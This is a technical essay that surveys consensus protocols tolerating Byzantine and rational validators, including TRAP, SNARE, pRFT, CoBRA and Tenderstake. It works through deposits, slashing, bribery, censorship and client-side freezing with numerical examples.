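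Converting a protocol that tolerates rational and crash nodes into one that tolerates rational and Byzantine nodes takes more work than the reverse, because Byzantine nodes can do things that neither rational nor crash nodes would. The construction makes every node pass on each signed message it receives and ignore any node caught signing conflicting messages. A node that double-signs then has the same effect as a silent one, which the original protocol already tolerates. Suppose the original protocol tolerates k rational and t crash nodes without baiting. The new one tolerates k − t rational and t Byzantine nodes if k ≥ t, and t − k crash and k Byzantine nodes if t ≥ k. Protocols that use baiting need a separate proof that it still works, since a Byzantine node cannot be relied on to betray the coalition for a reward.

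### How many branches can a coalition create?

TRAP sets its deposits on the assumption that the coalition spends its coins twice. A larger coalition could create three or more conflicting blocks and spend the same coins several times. *SNARE*, a draft from March 2026 marked as work in progress, uses a formula for how large the coalition must be to do this.

Suppose C coalition members sign all a conflicting blocks, and the n − C honest nodes each sign one. Every block needs q − C honest signatures to reach a quorum of q, so the coalition needs a(q − C) ≤ n − C. Solving for C gives

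C ≥ (aq − n)/(a − 1),

and rounding up gives the smallest coalition that can create a branches. With 100 nodes and a quorum of 67, two branches take 34 members and three take 51. TRAP's requirement of an honest majority therefore also rules out triple-spending.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh apply the formula to committees of n = 5f + 1 with a quorum of 4f + 1. Several recent protocols use this size, including Alpenglow, a new consensus protocol for the Solana blockchain. Committees of this size can save a round of voting but tolerate only 20% Byzantine nodes instead of 33%. The table shows the coalitions needed in a committee of 101, where f = 20 and the quorum is 81.

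| Branches | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 5 | 76 |

### Safety up to 60% without deposits

The formula covers a single vote in which each honest node signs once. In real protocols, nodes vote in several attempts, called views, each with its own leader. An honest node that saw no result in one view may support a different block in the next. A coalition of only 21 nodes can exploit this. In view 1, all 101 nodes vote for block X, but the attacker delays messages so that only one honest node sees 81 votes and pre-decides X. In view 2, the 21 members join 60 honest nodes that saw no result and complete a quorum for block Y.

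Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh prevent a fork by adding one more round. Each node reports the hash of its pre-decided block and the block's certificate to everyone, and accepts the block only after receiving 81 matching reports. An honest node reports only once, even across many views. Two blocks can both collect 81 reports only if at least 2 × 81 − 101 = 61 of the 101 nodes report twice, so a coalition of 60 cannot fork the chain. This method requires no deposits and also works against deceitful nodes. The round adds one message delay before a block is final, but the next view can start without waiting for it.

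This argument does not cover a shortcut in the draft's pseudocode, which lets a node that receives two conflicting certificates pick one of the blocks by a fixed rule without waiting for 81 matching reports. Suppose one honest node has pre-decided X and the other 79 have pre-decided Y. Some nodes may collect 81 reports for Y and accept it, while another hears about X early and accepts X under the rule. Without the shortcut, at most one block can be accepted, but the vote may get stuck. The nodes would then have to exclude the exposed members and vote again.

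The 60% also refers only to safety. If the coalition stops voting, the 41 honest nodes cannot produce a quorum of 81.

### Deposits for larger coalitions

*SNARE* needs the full trap for coalitions of 61 or more members. At that size, any fork exposes at least 3f + 1 = 61 double-signers instead of f + 1, so the reward can be 60 deposits and each deposit can be smaller. For a coalition of 20 Byzantine and 45 rational nodes, three traitors are enough. If a block is worth $10 million, each node has to deposit about $11,500, or 0.115% of the gain. For 20 Byzantine and 54 rational nodes, which could spend their coins three times, the deposit rises to about $48,000, or under 0.5% of the gain.

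That coalition of 74 out of 101 nodes, or about 73%, is the largest this version can handle. After the nodes exclude the 61 exposed members, the remaining 40 must hold an ordinary vote on who gets the reward. The vote works only if fewer than a third of the voters are faulty, so at most 13 of the 40 may belong to the coalition, and 61 + 13 = 74.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh suggest skipping the draw and paying every proven traitor a fixed reward. This would raise the limit to about 79%, but the deposit against double-spending would have to be about 1.6% of the gain, because the protocol might have to pay many traitors at once. They have not yet fully worked out this version.

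The analysis also improves the original TRAP. The coalition needs each double-signer's message on both sides of the fork and cannot tell which encrypted messages contain evidence, so it cannot keep a traitor's message from the honest nodes. If only lists from unexposed nodes count as proof of betrayal, neither part of TRAP's bound is needed, and the condition becomes n > max(3t, 9(k + t)/5). This raises the limit on the coalition's size from just under half the committee to just under 5/9. In a committee of 100 with 20 Byzantine nodes, the number of rational nodes allowed rises from 26 to 35.

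### What if the designer misjudges the loot?

Every deposit in TRAP and in the fork cases of *SNARE* is a multiple of G, the most that a coalition could steal by forking, so the designer has to know G. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli suggest adding up all the payments in the disputed blocks, and note that G could be as large as the market value of the whole system.

The estimate must also include bribes, and the smallest sufficient deposit leaves almost no margin for them. In the example with 39 rational nodes, betraying the coalition is worth 260 coins and joining it is worth 256, so a Byzantine node can reverse the choice by paying each member about 4 coins of its own. With the recommended deposit of 303 coins, betraying is worth 985, so the node would have to pay about 730 coins to each member it wants to keep.

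Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, limit the loot by tying it to what each validator owns. Each validator holds s staked coins and ℓ spendable coins in a fixed ratio. Their protocol also rewards traitors, and it needs only just over a third of the nodes to be honest. Naderi and Gramoli find that the stakes are enough to prevent a fork, even if Byzantine nodes use the loot for bribes, when s/ℓ > p², where p is the probability that an attempt to cut off part of the network succeeds. If p = 0.1, a stake of just over $10 is enough for $1,000 of spendable coins.

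The low stakes depend on p being small. Naderi and Gramoli argue that splitting a network is hard, and know of no successful double-spend on Bitcoin since 2013. But under the usual theoretical definition of partial synchrony, the attacker controls all delays until the network stabilises, so p could be 1, and validators would have to stake more than they keep. The rule also requires someone to check how much each validator owns, which suits regulated networks better than anonymous ones.

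### Do rational nodes want what the model assumes?

TRAP assumes that rational nodes care only about their average earnings. In the eight-traitor example, each traitor has a seven-in-eight chance of losing its deposit, so a cautious node might prefer the more certain share of the stolen money. *STAKE* removes this risk by dividing the reward equally among all traitors and later returning their stakes. Naderi and Gramoli do this because late messages make it impossible to tell who betrayed first.

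If the 39 supposedly rational nodes are deceitful, no reward will make them betray the coalition. The coalition then has 49 loyal members and needs only 34, so the fork succeeds. Except in the deposit-free case of *SNARE*, these protocols gain their extra tolerance entirely from nodes that would betray the coalition for a large enough reward.

The model also assumes that rational nodes lose if the chain halts. If they instead profit from halting it, they can stay silent, which leaves a traitor nothing to reveal. If they profit only from censorship, they can stay silent when an honest node proposes a block and vote normally when one of their own proposes a block without the unwanted transactions. The chain keeps growing, but those transactions never get in. Srivastava and Gujar prove that in both cases no protocol can give the full guarantee under partial synchrony when the coalition has at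 least a third but less than half of the nodes.

Finally, the nodes in TRAP make only one decision. Avarikioti and colleagues point out that this limits how much a coalition can double-spend, and that no such limit exists when the nodes decide on one block after another.

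## What changes when the protocol must decide block after block?

On a chain, a coalition can steal far more than the payments in one set of disputed blocks. While message delays separate two groups of honest nodes, both go on accepting blocks, and the coalition can repeatedly spend the same coins on both branches. In a committee of 100 with 10,000 coins of payments per block, TRAP's recommended deposit is about 303 coins. If the split lasts for ten blocks, the coalition might steal 100,000 coins, and each deposit would have to be about 3,030. Under partial synchrony, nobody knows in advance how long a split will last.

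A chain also has to let validators leave with their stake, so a coalition may collect its deposits before anyone has seen the evidence against it. Over many blocks, a coalition can censor a payment by leaving it out of every one, though a single omission does little harm.

### Silence that nobody can punish

Srivastava and Gujar model a chain as a series of rounds in which the nodes take turns as leader. A rational node adds up its payoffs from all rounds, giving less weight to later ones. The nodes that want to halt the chain (type 3) or censor it (type 2) cause the most trouble.

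In a network of 100 nodes with a quorum of 67, if a coalition of 34 stops voting, the 66 honest nodes are one vote short, and type 3 nodes profit in every round. Larger deposits would not help, because nobody can prove that a silent node broke the rules.

A coalition with type 2 nodes votes only for its own members' blocks. Its members lead 34 of every 100 rounds, so the chain grows at about a third of its normal speed and leaves out the payment that the coalition wants to stop. Srivastava and Gujar state that encrypting transactions does not solve this problem, although a coalition that cannot read them would have to leave out other transactions as well as its target.

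They conclude that no protocol can withstand either type when the coalition has at least a third but less than half of the nodes, but the proof has a gap for small quorums. They infer that the honest nodes cannot form a quorum alone because a quorum must contain more than half of the nodes, but the honest nodes are themselves a majority. With 100 nodes, a protocol built for at most 18 Byzantine nodes can use a quorum of 60, so 66 honest nodes can continue without the coalition. The coalition could still fork the chain, since two quorums of 60 may share only 20 nodes, but the fork would leave signatures as evidence.

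### Can a coalition hold together over many rounds?

TRAP has an equilibrium in which rational nodes support the fork, and repeating the protocol gives them another reason to support it. Srivastava and Gujar consider a coalition whose members play a grim-trigger strategy, cooperating until one of them betrays the coalition and then never cooperating again.

In the earlier example with two rational nodes, each could earn 5,000 coins by joining a fork or 5,280 by betraying it, so betrayal was better in a single decision. If the coalition could fork in every round, a loyal member would earn 5,000 each time, but a traitor would gain the extra 280 only once. Loyalty would then be better for any node that values the next round's income at more than about 5% of this round's.

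This argument works only if the coalition can fork more than once. But after a successful fork, the honest nodes eventually compare certificates and can exclude the double-signers, which ends the game. The formal proof avoids this problem by considering only coalitions so large that a single traitor cannot stop the fork and therefore earns nothing.

### Safety from a larger quorum

Srivastava and Gujar's own protocol, pRFT (practical Rational Fault Tolerance), does without traitors. It works under partial synchrony if all rational nodes are of type 1, meaning that they profit only from a fork, and if t < n/4 and k + t < n/2. Let f be the largest whole number below n/4. The quorum is n − f, and each round runs as follows:

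1. The leader proposes a block, and the other nodes send everyone a signed vote for it.
2. A node that has collected a quorum of votes sends everyone a commit message with those votes attached.
3. A node that has collected a quorum of commit messages accepts the block tentatively and sends all of them on to everyone.
4. Each node compares the signatures it has received. If at most f nodes signed twice, it finalises the block. If more did, it publishes the evidence, and the protocol burns the offenders' deposits.

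If messages take too long, the nodes abandon the round and move on to the next leader.

With 100 nodes, f is 24 and the quorum is 76. A coalition of C members can fork the chain only if the honest nodes split into two groups that can each reach 76 votes with the coalition's help. This requires 2(76 − C) ≤ 100 − C, or C ≥ 52. The model allows coalitions of at most 49. A fork is therefore impossible, so double-signing can never earn a rational node more than following the protocol.

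The assumption about rational nodes matters for liveness instead. With 24 Byzantine, 25 rational and 51 honest nodes, the honest nodes need 25 more votes. If the Byzantine nodes stay silent, every rational node has to vote. Type 1 nodes do vote, because they lose when the chain halts. Malkhi and colleagues made the same tradeoff with their alive-but-corrupt nodes.

The extra rounds of signatures require a lot of communication. Srivastava and Gujar calculate that the number of messages grows with the cube of the committee size n and the amount of data with its fourth power, so doubling the committee multiplies the data by 16. Other protocols that identify double-signers require similar amounts of communication.

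### What CoBRA has to guarantee

pRFT has no answer to rational nodes that someone pays to censor. CoBRA, which Avarikioti and colleagues designed for payment chains, takes on both forks and censorship.

A protocol is (n, k, t)-resilient if it stays safe and live with t Byzantine and k rational validators while the remaining validators follow the rules. A second property, (n, k, t)-coalition-compliance, which an earlier version of the paper called rational robustness, connects resilience to incentives. It requires that every strategy by which a rational validator could contribute to a fork or to permanent censorship is weakly dominated by a harmless strategy, even if all rational and Byzantine validators collude.

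Coalition-compliance does not require that following the protocol be the best choice. If someone offers a validator more to leave out a transaction than the fee for including it, the validator earns more by waiting, and no reward rule could prevent this. The definition therefore allows delay, provided that every valid transaction is eventually included.

Clients, such as a merchant's payment software, are silent in this model. They do not follow the voting or talk to each other, and they decide whether to accept a payment based only on a certificate that a validator shows them. A client must never accept a payment that no honest validator has in its ledger.

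### Why partial synchrony is not enough

Avarikioti and colleagues prove that, under partial synchrony, no quorum-based protocol with silent clients is (n, k, t)-resilient if t ≥ ⌈h/2⌉. In outline:

1. The chain must survive if the t Byzantine validators never vote, so the quorum q is at most n − t = k + h.
2. The attacker splits the honest validators into two halves and delays all messages between them. Each half has at most t members, so to the other half it looks like a group of silent Byzantine validators, and both halves must carry on.
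3. The coalition signs with both halves. Even with the smaller half, it has t + k + ⌊h/2⌋ ≥ k + h ≥ q signatures, so both branches get certificates, and the rational validators spend the same coins on each.
4. A client cannot wait for evidence of the fork, because there is no limit on how late it may arrive. Nor can it demand more than n − t signatures.
5. The coalition members withdraw their stake on both branches. However long the withdrawal period is, messages can be slow for longer, so any gain makes the fork worthwhile.

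The last step adapts a theorem by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden about when slashing can punish an attacker.

The paper's summary instead describes the result as a failure once Byzantine and rational validators together exceed a third. This follows if the Byzantine validators are already at the classical maximum. With 33 Byzantine and 67 honest validators, ⌈h/2⌉ is 34 and the theorem does not apply. If one honest validator becomes rational, 66 honest ones remain, ⌈h/2⌉ falls to 33, and no protocol works. The Byzantine and rational validators then total 34, just over a third.

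With fewer Byzantine validators, a larger coalition may be tolerable. TRAP's bound requires n > 3k/2 + 3t. Since n = t + k + h, this means h > 2t + k/2, and so t < h/2. The theorem therefore rules out none of the cases that TRAP's bound allows.

Another theorem shows why TRAP's method still fails on a chain. If nothing limits the coalition's spendable coins, its bribes or the rewards it earns, no protocol works with a quorum of t + k + ⌊h/2⌋ or less. Rational validators can spend their coins on both branches, earn them back as rewards and spend them again until their gains from double-spending exceed the deposits of a whole quorum. No reward funded by other validators' deposits is then large enough to persuade a member to betray the coalition.

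With 100 validators and the usual quorum of 67, this rules out every coalition of 34 or more, which gives the one-third limit again. A larger quorum avoids that limit. With 10 Byzantine and 39 rational validators, any quorum from 75 to 90 prevents a fork and can still form without the Byzantine votes. In general, a quorum of n − t works if k < n − 3t, provided that rational validators keep voting to earn their rewards.

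### Why a known delay is not enough either

If every message arrives within a known time, honest validators can detect a fork and slash the culprits before they withdraw their stake. But silent clients remain exposed, because a coalition that can form a quorum by itself can produce certificates that no honest validator has signed or seen.

Suppose such a coalition makes a separate block for each of 12 merchants and spends the same coin in every block. Each merchant sees a valid certificate and hands over the goods. The coalition gives up one coin and receives goods worth 12, which more than covers the loss of a stake of 10. If the stake were larger, the attack would only need more merchants, and when the stake is set, nobody knows how many there will be.

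The coalition can do this whenever t ≥ h, since it then has t + k ≥ k + h ≥ q members. With 33 Byzantine validators out of 100, it needs 34 rational ones, for a total of 67, which is where the two-thirds limit comes from. The newest version of the paper gives the condition as t + k ≥ h, but the proof requires t ≥ h, and the printed condition would rule out CoBRA itself.

### Limiting how much a fork can steal

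CoBRA reaches this limit. In a committee of n = 3f + 1, it tolerates up to f Byzantine validators and up to 2f Byzantine and rational validators combined. The table shows how many rational validators each approach tolerates in a committee of 100.

| Byzantine validators | TRAP, one decision | pRFT | Quorum of n − t | CoBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 39 | 69 | 56 |
| 20 | 26 | 29 | 39 | 46 |
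| 24 | 18 | 25 | 27 | 42 |
| 33 | 0 | Not covered | 0 | 33 |

Only CoBRA needs a known limit on message delay, Δ*, that holds at all times. This limit may be much longer than a normal delay because it has to cover network failures. If the limit turns out to be wrong, CoBRA still withstands 33 Byzantine validators, as long as the others are honest.

Making every payment wait for Δ* would be safe but slow. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can finalise everything sooner unless something limits the money involved. CoBRA imposes such a limit by changing only the rule for when a block counts as final:

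1. A validator that receives a quorum certificate passes it on to the others and notes the time.
2. If Δ* passes without a conflicting certificate, the validator finalises the block.
3. Among newer blocks, it finalises only those whose payments add up to at most D coins, where D is one validator's stake.
4. It signs a finality vote for each block it has finalised, and proposers include these votes in later blocks. A client accepts a payment when it sees 2f + 1 finality votes.
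5. A validator that sees conflicting certificates stops finalising blocks.

The coalition can cast at most 2f votes, so at least one honest validator has applied the cap to anything a client accepts.

Suppose D is 1,000 coins and the committee has 33 Byzantine, 33 rational and 34 honest validators. The most damaging fork has 34 branches with one honest validator on each. Every honest validator finalises up to 1,000 coins of payments before it learns of the other branches, so the coalition can spend the same 1,000 coins 34 times. One of those payments is genuine, so the coalition steals 33,000 coins through the other 33. If the Byzantine validators give up their share, each rational validator receives 1,000 coins, which equals the stake it loses. With two branches, the coalition needs only 17 rational validators, but each gets about 59 coins.

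A tie is enough in this model because rational validators deviate only for a strict gain, but it leaves little room for error. The formula for a forker's profit includes the stolen coins but no bribe, so a bribe slightly larger than a validator's future rewards could make the worst fork profitable. A cap below D would provide a margin, but more payments would have to wait.

### Skipping the wait when most validators have signed

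The cap assumes that honest validators could be spread over many branches. If most of them have visibly signed the same one, the coalition has less to work with, and CoBRA raises the cap. With 100 validators and a stake of 1,000 coins, the rule works out as follows:

| Validators who signed the branch within Δ* | Payments finalised without waiting |
|---|---|
| 67 to 75 | 1,000 coins |
| 76 | 1,375 coins |
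| 80 | 1,650 coins |
| 84 | About 2,060 coins |
| 85 or more | No limit |

The last row is the strongest-chain rule, which applies at just over five-sixths of the validators. Of 85 signers, at most 66 belong to the coalition, so at least 19 are honest. A second branch with 85 signers would need another 19 honest validators, but there are only 34 in total.

To see how often chains reach this level, Avarikioti and colleagues examined one million consecutive blocks of Cosmos, a proof-of-stake chain. More than 99% exceeded the five-sixths threshold. At about six seconds per block, the sample covers roughly 69 days, though the paper does not give the dates. The longest run below the threshold was 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes.

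The median daily volume on Cosmos was $17 million, or about $180,000 every 15 minutes. The smallest stake of an active validator was about $470,000, so the basic cap would have covered a 15-minute period. At the same volume, the cap would last about 40 minutes, and less on a busy day. For Ethereum, the paper cites the block explorer Beaconscan, which showed in September 2024 that average daily participation had consistently been above 99%.

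These figures describe chains in ordinary operation. During an attack, 16 silent validators out of 100 are enough to switch off the strongest-chain rule. Payments above the cap would then have to wait for Δ* but would remain safe.

### Collecting the stake

The threat of slashing works only if validators cannot leave too soon. CoBRA makes them wait more than 2Δ* after they ask to withdraw, and they cannot vote during that time. Validators that sign conflicting finality votes can never withdraw.

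One Δ* would be too short. Suppose Δ* is one hour and an honest validator finalises a block at noon. Just before one o'clock, the coalition could persuade a second honest validator that has not yet heard about that block to finalise a conflicting one. The first validator might not learn of the conflicting block until almost two o'clock.

### Paying for censorship until the money runs out

CoBRA pays its validators only from transaction fees, once per window, which is a series of rounds long enough for every validator to lead at least once. In a committee of 100, a window pays out only if at least 67 different validators had blocks accepted. The coalition has at most 66 members, so if it blocks every honest proposer, it also stops its own income. The Byzantine validators in this model have staked everything they own, so they can pay bribes only from saved rewards. Once these run out, rational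 validators return to voting, an honest proposer gets a block accepted, and the censored payment is included.

"Eventually" could be a long time. Suppose 100 validators split 1,000 coins in fees equally in each window. If 33 Byzantine validators refuse to vote for any block that contains a certain payment, they need only one rational validator to join them, because the other 66 votes are one short of a quorum. A bribe of 11 coins per window exceeds the 10 coins that this validator gives up. The Byzantine validators earn 330 coins in one normal window, enough to pay the bribe for 30 windows.

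If leaders are chosen at random, a window must last about 1,150 rounds, or almost two hours at six seconds per round, to give all 100 validators a turn with 99.9% probability. The income from two hours of honest work could therefore delay a payment for more than two days, and a month's savings could delay it for years. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti et al.) also allows for an adversary that spends its rewards on bribes to censor.

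CoBRA's result is consistent with Srivastava and Gujar's theorem about type 2 nodes because the two assume different incentives. Type 2 nodes profit from censorship in every round, indefinitely, whereas CoBRA's rational validators profit from it only while somebody pays them. CoBRA counts a validator with an outside reason to censor as Byzantine.

The reward rule also has a flaw as printed. The payout is supposed to grow with the number of votes in the blocks, so that proposers do not leave out one another's votes. But the formula adds up the votes in all of a window's blocks and caps the sum at n. Any window that pays has at least 67 blocks with at least 67 votes each, which puts the sum far above the cap of 100, so a few missing votes make no difference. Using the average number of votes per block would keep the payout sensitive to them.

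### Refunds when too many validators are Byzantine

If 34 to 66 of the 100 validators are Byzantine, slashing does not deter them and they can fork the chain. The cap then works as insurance, because the stakes of the validators who caused the fork can cover clients' losses. Clients can lose at most 33 × 1,000 = 33,000 coins, while at least 34 validators, with stakes worth 34,000 coins, must have signed conflicting finality votes.

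When honest validators discover the fork, they stop finalising blocks and exchange all the certificates they have. They exclude the exposed validators, which leaves at most 66. All 34 honest validators remain and form a majority, which agrees on a list of every block that a client may have accepted. They then go back to the last state that is more than 2Δ* old and carry out the payments from all branches in a fixed order. If a payer's coins have already gone to someone else, the slashed stakes cover the payment. The protocol burns the remaining slashed stake and restarts from the resulting state. Clients do not have to do anything, and the refunds require no new coins.

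Each attempt to agree takes 8Δ*, and a Byzantine leader can waste it. If Δ* is an hour, 30 wasted attempts take ten days. The mechanism also assumes that the attackers want to keep the chain running, because 34 validators who stop voting can halt it without leaving evidence.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Both impossibility theorems rely on silent clients. In the attack on 12 merchants, any two could discover the fraud by comparing certificates. Clients that communicate and wait can stay safe against much larger coalitions, even if no validator is honest. Silent clients are still worth protecting, because a shop may want to hand over the goods as soon as it sees a certificate.

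Assuming that rational validators ignore promises rules out less bribery than it seems to, because a briber can use a contract instead. Avarikioti and colleagues themselves describe one that pays validators every second block as long as a targeted client's balance has not changed. The contract is on the chain's own ledger, so its payments are credible. The proof that censorship ends depends on how much money is available for the contract, and a wealthy outsider could fund it for much longer than Byzantine validators could from their rewards.

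The proofs also assume a fixed set of validators with equal stakes. To let validators join, the paper proposes that a newcomer wait 2Δ* while the existing validators send it any evidence of past forks. This keeps a newcomer from unknowingly helping a coalition to withdraw. But the proposal assumes that at least a third of the active validators are honest each time the membership changes, which the protocol does not ensure.

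Finally, validators can apply the cap only if they know what each transaction is worth. Payments in the chain's own coin are easy to value, but other tokens, digital collectibles and transactions that settle thousands of payments from another network are difficult. Avarikioti and colleagues suggest that senders state an estimated value. A recipient who disagrees with the estimate can wait either for 2Δ* to pass or for enough validators to sign.

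## Can consensus work with no honest validator?

CoBRA needs more than a third of its validators to be honest, and TRAP and pRFT need a majority. Nobody can check how many honest validators a chain has, so some researchers have tried to do without them. McMenamin and colleagues choose rewards and penalties so that every profit-seeking validator prefers to follow the protocol, but they leave out collusion. In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti and colleagues assume validators may collude and take bribes, and protect users by changing the users' own software.

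### When every validator is Byzantine or rational

McMenamin and colleagues call their model ByRa, short for Byzantine or rational. Its rational nodes try to maximize their long-run stake and choose at random between strategies that pay the same. The adversary starts with less than α, the share of stake at which it could break the underlying protocol. Under partial synchrony, α is one third.

A protocol achieves consensus in this model if nodes owning more than 1 − α of the stake are almost certain to follow it in every round. In a committee of 100 validators with equal stakes, at least 67 must always follow. The model uses two properties to describe when this happens:

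- Strong incentive compatibility in expectation means that following the protocol eventually gives a rational node strictly more stake, on average, than any other strategy. Cheating may pay for a few rounds but must lose in the long run.
- Fairness means that the adversary's share of the stake almost certainly never rises above its starting level.

The main theorem is that a protocol achieves consensus in the ByRa model if and only if it has both properties. The proof takes four steps:

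1. A rational node considers only strategies that no other strategy beats, and picks one of them at random. It is almost certain to follow the protocol only if the protocol beats everything else, which is what strong incentive compatibility means.
2. Suppose a protocol lacks that property and the adversary owns 33 of the 100 validators. There is then a real chance that a rational validator deviates, which leaves only 66 that follow.
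3. Suppose instead that the protocol is unfair. An adversary that starts just below one third then has a real chance of growing past it.
4. If the protocol has both properties, all rational nodes follow it and they always own more than two-thirds of the stake, as the definition requires.

The proof is short largely because, in this model, a protocol fails whenever too many nodes deviate, even if their deviations are harmless. The theorem therefore does not show that an unfair protocol must fork. Fairness is also a strict condition. If each block paid its whole reward to one randomly chosen validator, the adversary's share would often rise above its starting level by chance.

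### What Tenderstake adds to Tendermint

McMenamin and colleagues modified Tendermint to show that a protocol can have both properties, and called the result Tenderstake. In Tendermint, validators take turns proposing a block. The others send a prevote for it, then a precommit once they receive prevotes from more than two-thirds of the stake. Precommits from more than two-thirds of the stake make the block final. A validator that waits too long for messages votes for no block, and eventually the next proposer gets a turn.

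Tenderstake requires every proposal and vote to include a proof of transition, made up of the earlier signed messages that entitled the sender to take that step. A precommit for a block, for example, must come with the prevotes for that block. This makes it possible to prove many deviations that would otherwise stay hidden. A validator loses its whole stake if it sends a message with no valid proof, contradicts itself, proposes an invalid block or makes a false accusation.

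The reward rule keeps a one-time gain from growing. Suppose a validator owns 10% of the stake and each block pays 100 coins in total, so the validator earns 10 coins per block. If the protocol slashes another validator that owned 20%, the first validator's share rises to 12.5%, but the protocol cuts the block reward to 80 coins, so the validator still earns 10. It also receives a single bonus of 10 × 20% = 2 coins, which gives it a reason to report offenders. Its bonuses cannot total more than 10 coins, because the slashed shares cannot exceed 100%. Sending an invalid message can therefore earn this validator less than 20 coins, once, and costs it its entire stake. If a larger share also meant larger rewards in every later block, a small early gain could eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

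Staying silent and waiting for the wrong length of time are the two deviations that leave no evidence. McMenamin and colleagues argue that silence is unprofitable because each vote slightly raises the expected speed of the chain, and more blocks bring more rewards. They let each validator choose its own waiting time. A validator that never waits cannot help finalise a block, and one that waits forever may get stuck if a proposer is unresponsive. If many attempts in a row fail, a rational validator concludes that its waiting time is too short and lengthens it.

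The argument about silence holds only if voting and checking cost nothing. Tenderstake pays every validator in proportion to its stake, whether or not it voted, so even a small cost could outweigh the slight gain in speed from voting. Validators would then free-ride, as in the committee game.

### Proofs that assume what they should show

McMenamin and colleagues criticise earlier work for proving only that a selfish node should follow the protocol when honest nodes already do. Their main example is Fruitchains, a blockchain protocol designed to distribute rewards fairly. Its designers conclude that selfish nodes have no reason to deviate because rewards are fair if a majority follows the protocol. That does not explain why the majority would follow the protocol if its members were selfish too. McMenamin and colleagues find the same gap in FairLedger, a protocol for financial institutions,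 and in an analysis of Casper, an earlier voting protocol for Ethereum.

They credit Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues with modeling consensus without honest nodes, but object that the committee game assumes voters get paid, even though a proposer may omit their votes.

In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti and colleagues object that models like ByRa assume that rational validators act independently, although real validators often coordinate in pools and can make a double-spend profitable by acting together.

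Tenderstake does not cover this danger, for two reasons. First, its utility function counts only stake on the chain, so goods that a double-spender takes from a merchant are worth nothing in the model. A ByRa node in R's place in the four-node example would count the stake it loses but not the 25 coins it gains. Second, Tenderstake treats any message outside the protocol's formats as an offence, including an attempt to arrange collusion, but it catches only messages that a validator signs with its protocol key. Validators who make a deal by telephone leave no such evidence, and a single deal can be enough to fork the chain.

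### Letting clients compare certificates

*CoBRA* proves that no quorum-based protocol with silent clients can work if validators can collude and none is honest, even when messages arrive on time. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore use clients that communicate.

The idea comes from Sridhar, Zindros and Tse (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, who describe an attacker with most of a chain's stake. She sends the same coins to two exchanges, run by Alice and Bob, and gives each a valid certificate for a different fork. Their solution, the freezing gadget, is a rule for the clients' software:

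1. A client that receives a certificate passes it on to everyone.
2. It waits for Δ, the longest time a message can take.
3. If it has seen no conflicting certificate by then, it confirms the block. Otherwise it freezes, which means that it confirms neither history.

If Alice confirms a block at noon, she passed on its certificate at least Δ earlier, so Bob has it by noon and will never confirm a conflicting block. This argument does not depend on validators, so it holds even if all of them are corrupt. Tendermint's client comes close to this rule. As Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, it stops when it detects two confirmed blocks at the same height, but it may already have accepted one of them. Waiting for Δ before accepting a block would close this gap.

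The same paper works out the largest share of corrupt validators a protocol can survive with different kinds of client. The table gives the results for a network with a known Δ, where validators are always online and each is either honest or Byzantine.

| Clients | Largest corrupt share if safety and liveness count equally | If safety matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Just under 50% | The two limits must add up to less than 100%, for example 79% for safety and 20% for liveness |
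| Communicating, sometimes offline | Just under 50% | 100% for safety, just under 50% for liveness |
| Communicating, always online | Just under 100% | No trade-off needed |

Clients that go offline are harder to protect because they cannot tell when a message was first sent. Suppose half the validators are corrupt, and they ignore the others and build their own version of the chain in private. When they publish it, a client that was online throughout knows that it arrived late, but one that has just come back online sees two histories with equal support.

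### One honest full node

Avarikioti and colleagues want to protect clients that go offline in a system with no honest validators. In their committee, described earlier, f of the 3f + 1 validators are Byzantine and the rest are rational. Avarikioti and colleagues need only one honest full node, which stores certificates and passes them on. This node must have been online since the chain began and be able to exchange messages with every client, but nobody knows which one it is. The researchers call this assumption existential honesty.

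Clients in this model talk only to validators and full nodes, so a certificate needs up to Δ to reach the honest full node and up to Δ more to reach other clients. Each client therefore waits 2Δ. When a client wakes up, it first requests all stored certificates, and the reply also arrives within 2Δ.

For example, let Δ be 10 seconds, and suppose a coalition certifies two conflicting blocks, X and Y. One merchant receives the certificate for X at 12:00:00, and another receives the certificate for Y at 12:00:05. The second merchant would confirm Y at 12:00:25, but it hears about X by 12:00:20 and freezes. The first merchant may confirm X at 12:00:20, because it might not hear about Y until 12:00:25. It then freezes too, but keeps X as confirmed. The first merchant has handed over goods for a payment in X, and no other client will contradict that payment.

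A quorum of bribed validators could also certify a block that creates coins out of nothing, and no conflicting certificate would expose it. Each client therefore has to execute every transaction itself and reject invalid blocks, which is much more work than checking signatures.

These assumptions avoid the known impossibility results. A known Δ avoids the theorem about partial synchrony, and clients that relay certificates and wait avoid the theorem about silent clients. The honest full node only partly solves the problem of clients that go offline. It ensures that a waking client sees the true history, but the client cannot tell this node from a dishonest one with a rival history. A client that sees rival histories freezes, which preserves safety. It can keep confirming blocks only if nobody creates a rival history, and that depends on financial incentives.

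### What it costs to freeze everyone

Validators gain nothing from forking in this model, because no two merchants confirm conflicting blocks. The chain therefore doesn't need CoBRA's cap on payments, and a stake only has to exceed the fees of one block. But every payment must wait 2Δ, a delay that CoBRA mostly avoids.

An adversary may still want to freeze the clients by causing a fork. With f = 33 and q = 67, at least one rational validator must sign both blocks. Suppose each validator has staked 1,000 coins and a block carries at most 67 coins in fees, which the protocol divides equally among its 67 signers. A rational validator that signs twice loses 1,000 coins and gains at most one block reward of 1 coin, so it wants a bribe of more than 999. The adversary earns at most 33 coins from the block and must find more than 966 elsewhere. Under the general theorem's simpler bound, no client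 freezes if the adversary's own budget is at most the stake minus the fees of a full block, which is 933 coins here.

That theorem compares each bribe with the adversary's income from the same block. As Avarikioti and colleagues acknowledge, an adversary that saves its income can pay larger bribes. At 33 coins per block, it has enough for the bribe after 31 blocks, or about three minutes if a block takes six seconds. If stakes were a thousand times larger, saving would take about two days. The adversary would also lose its own 33 validators' stakes, but that does not deter a Byzantine adversary.

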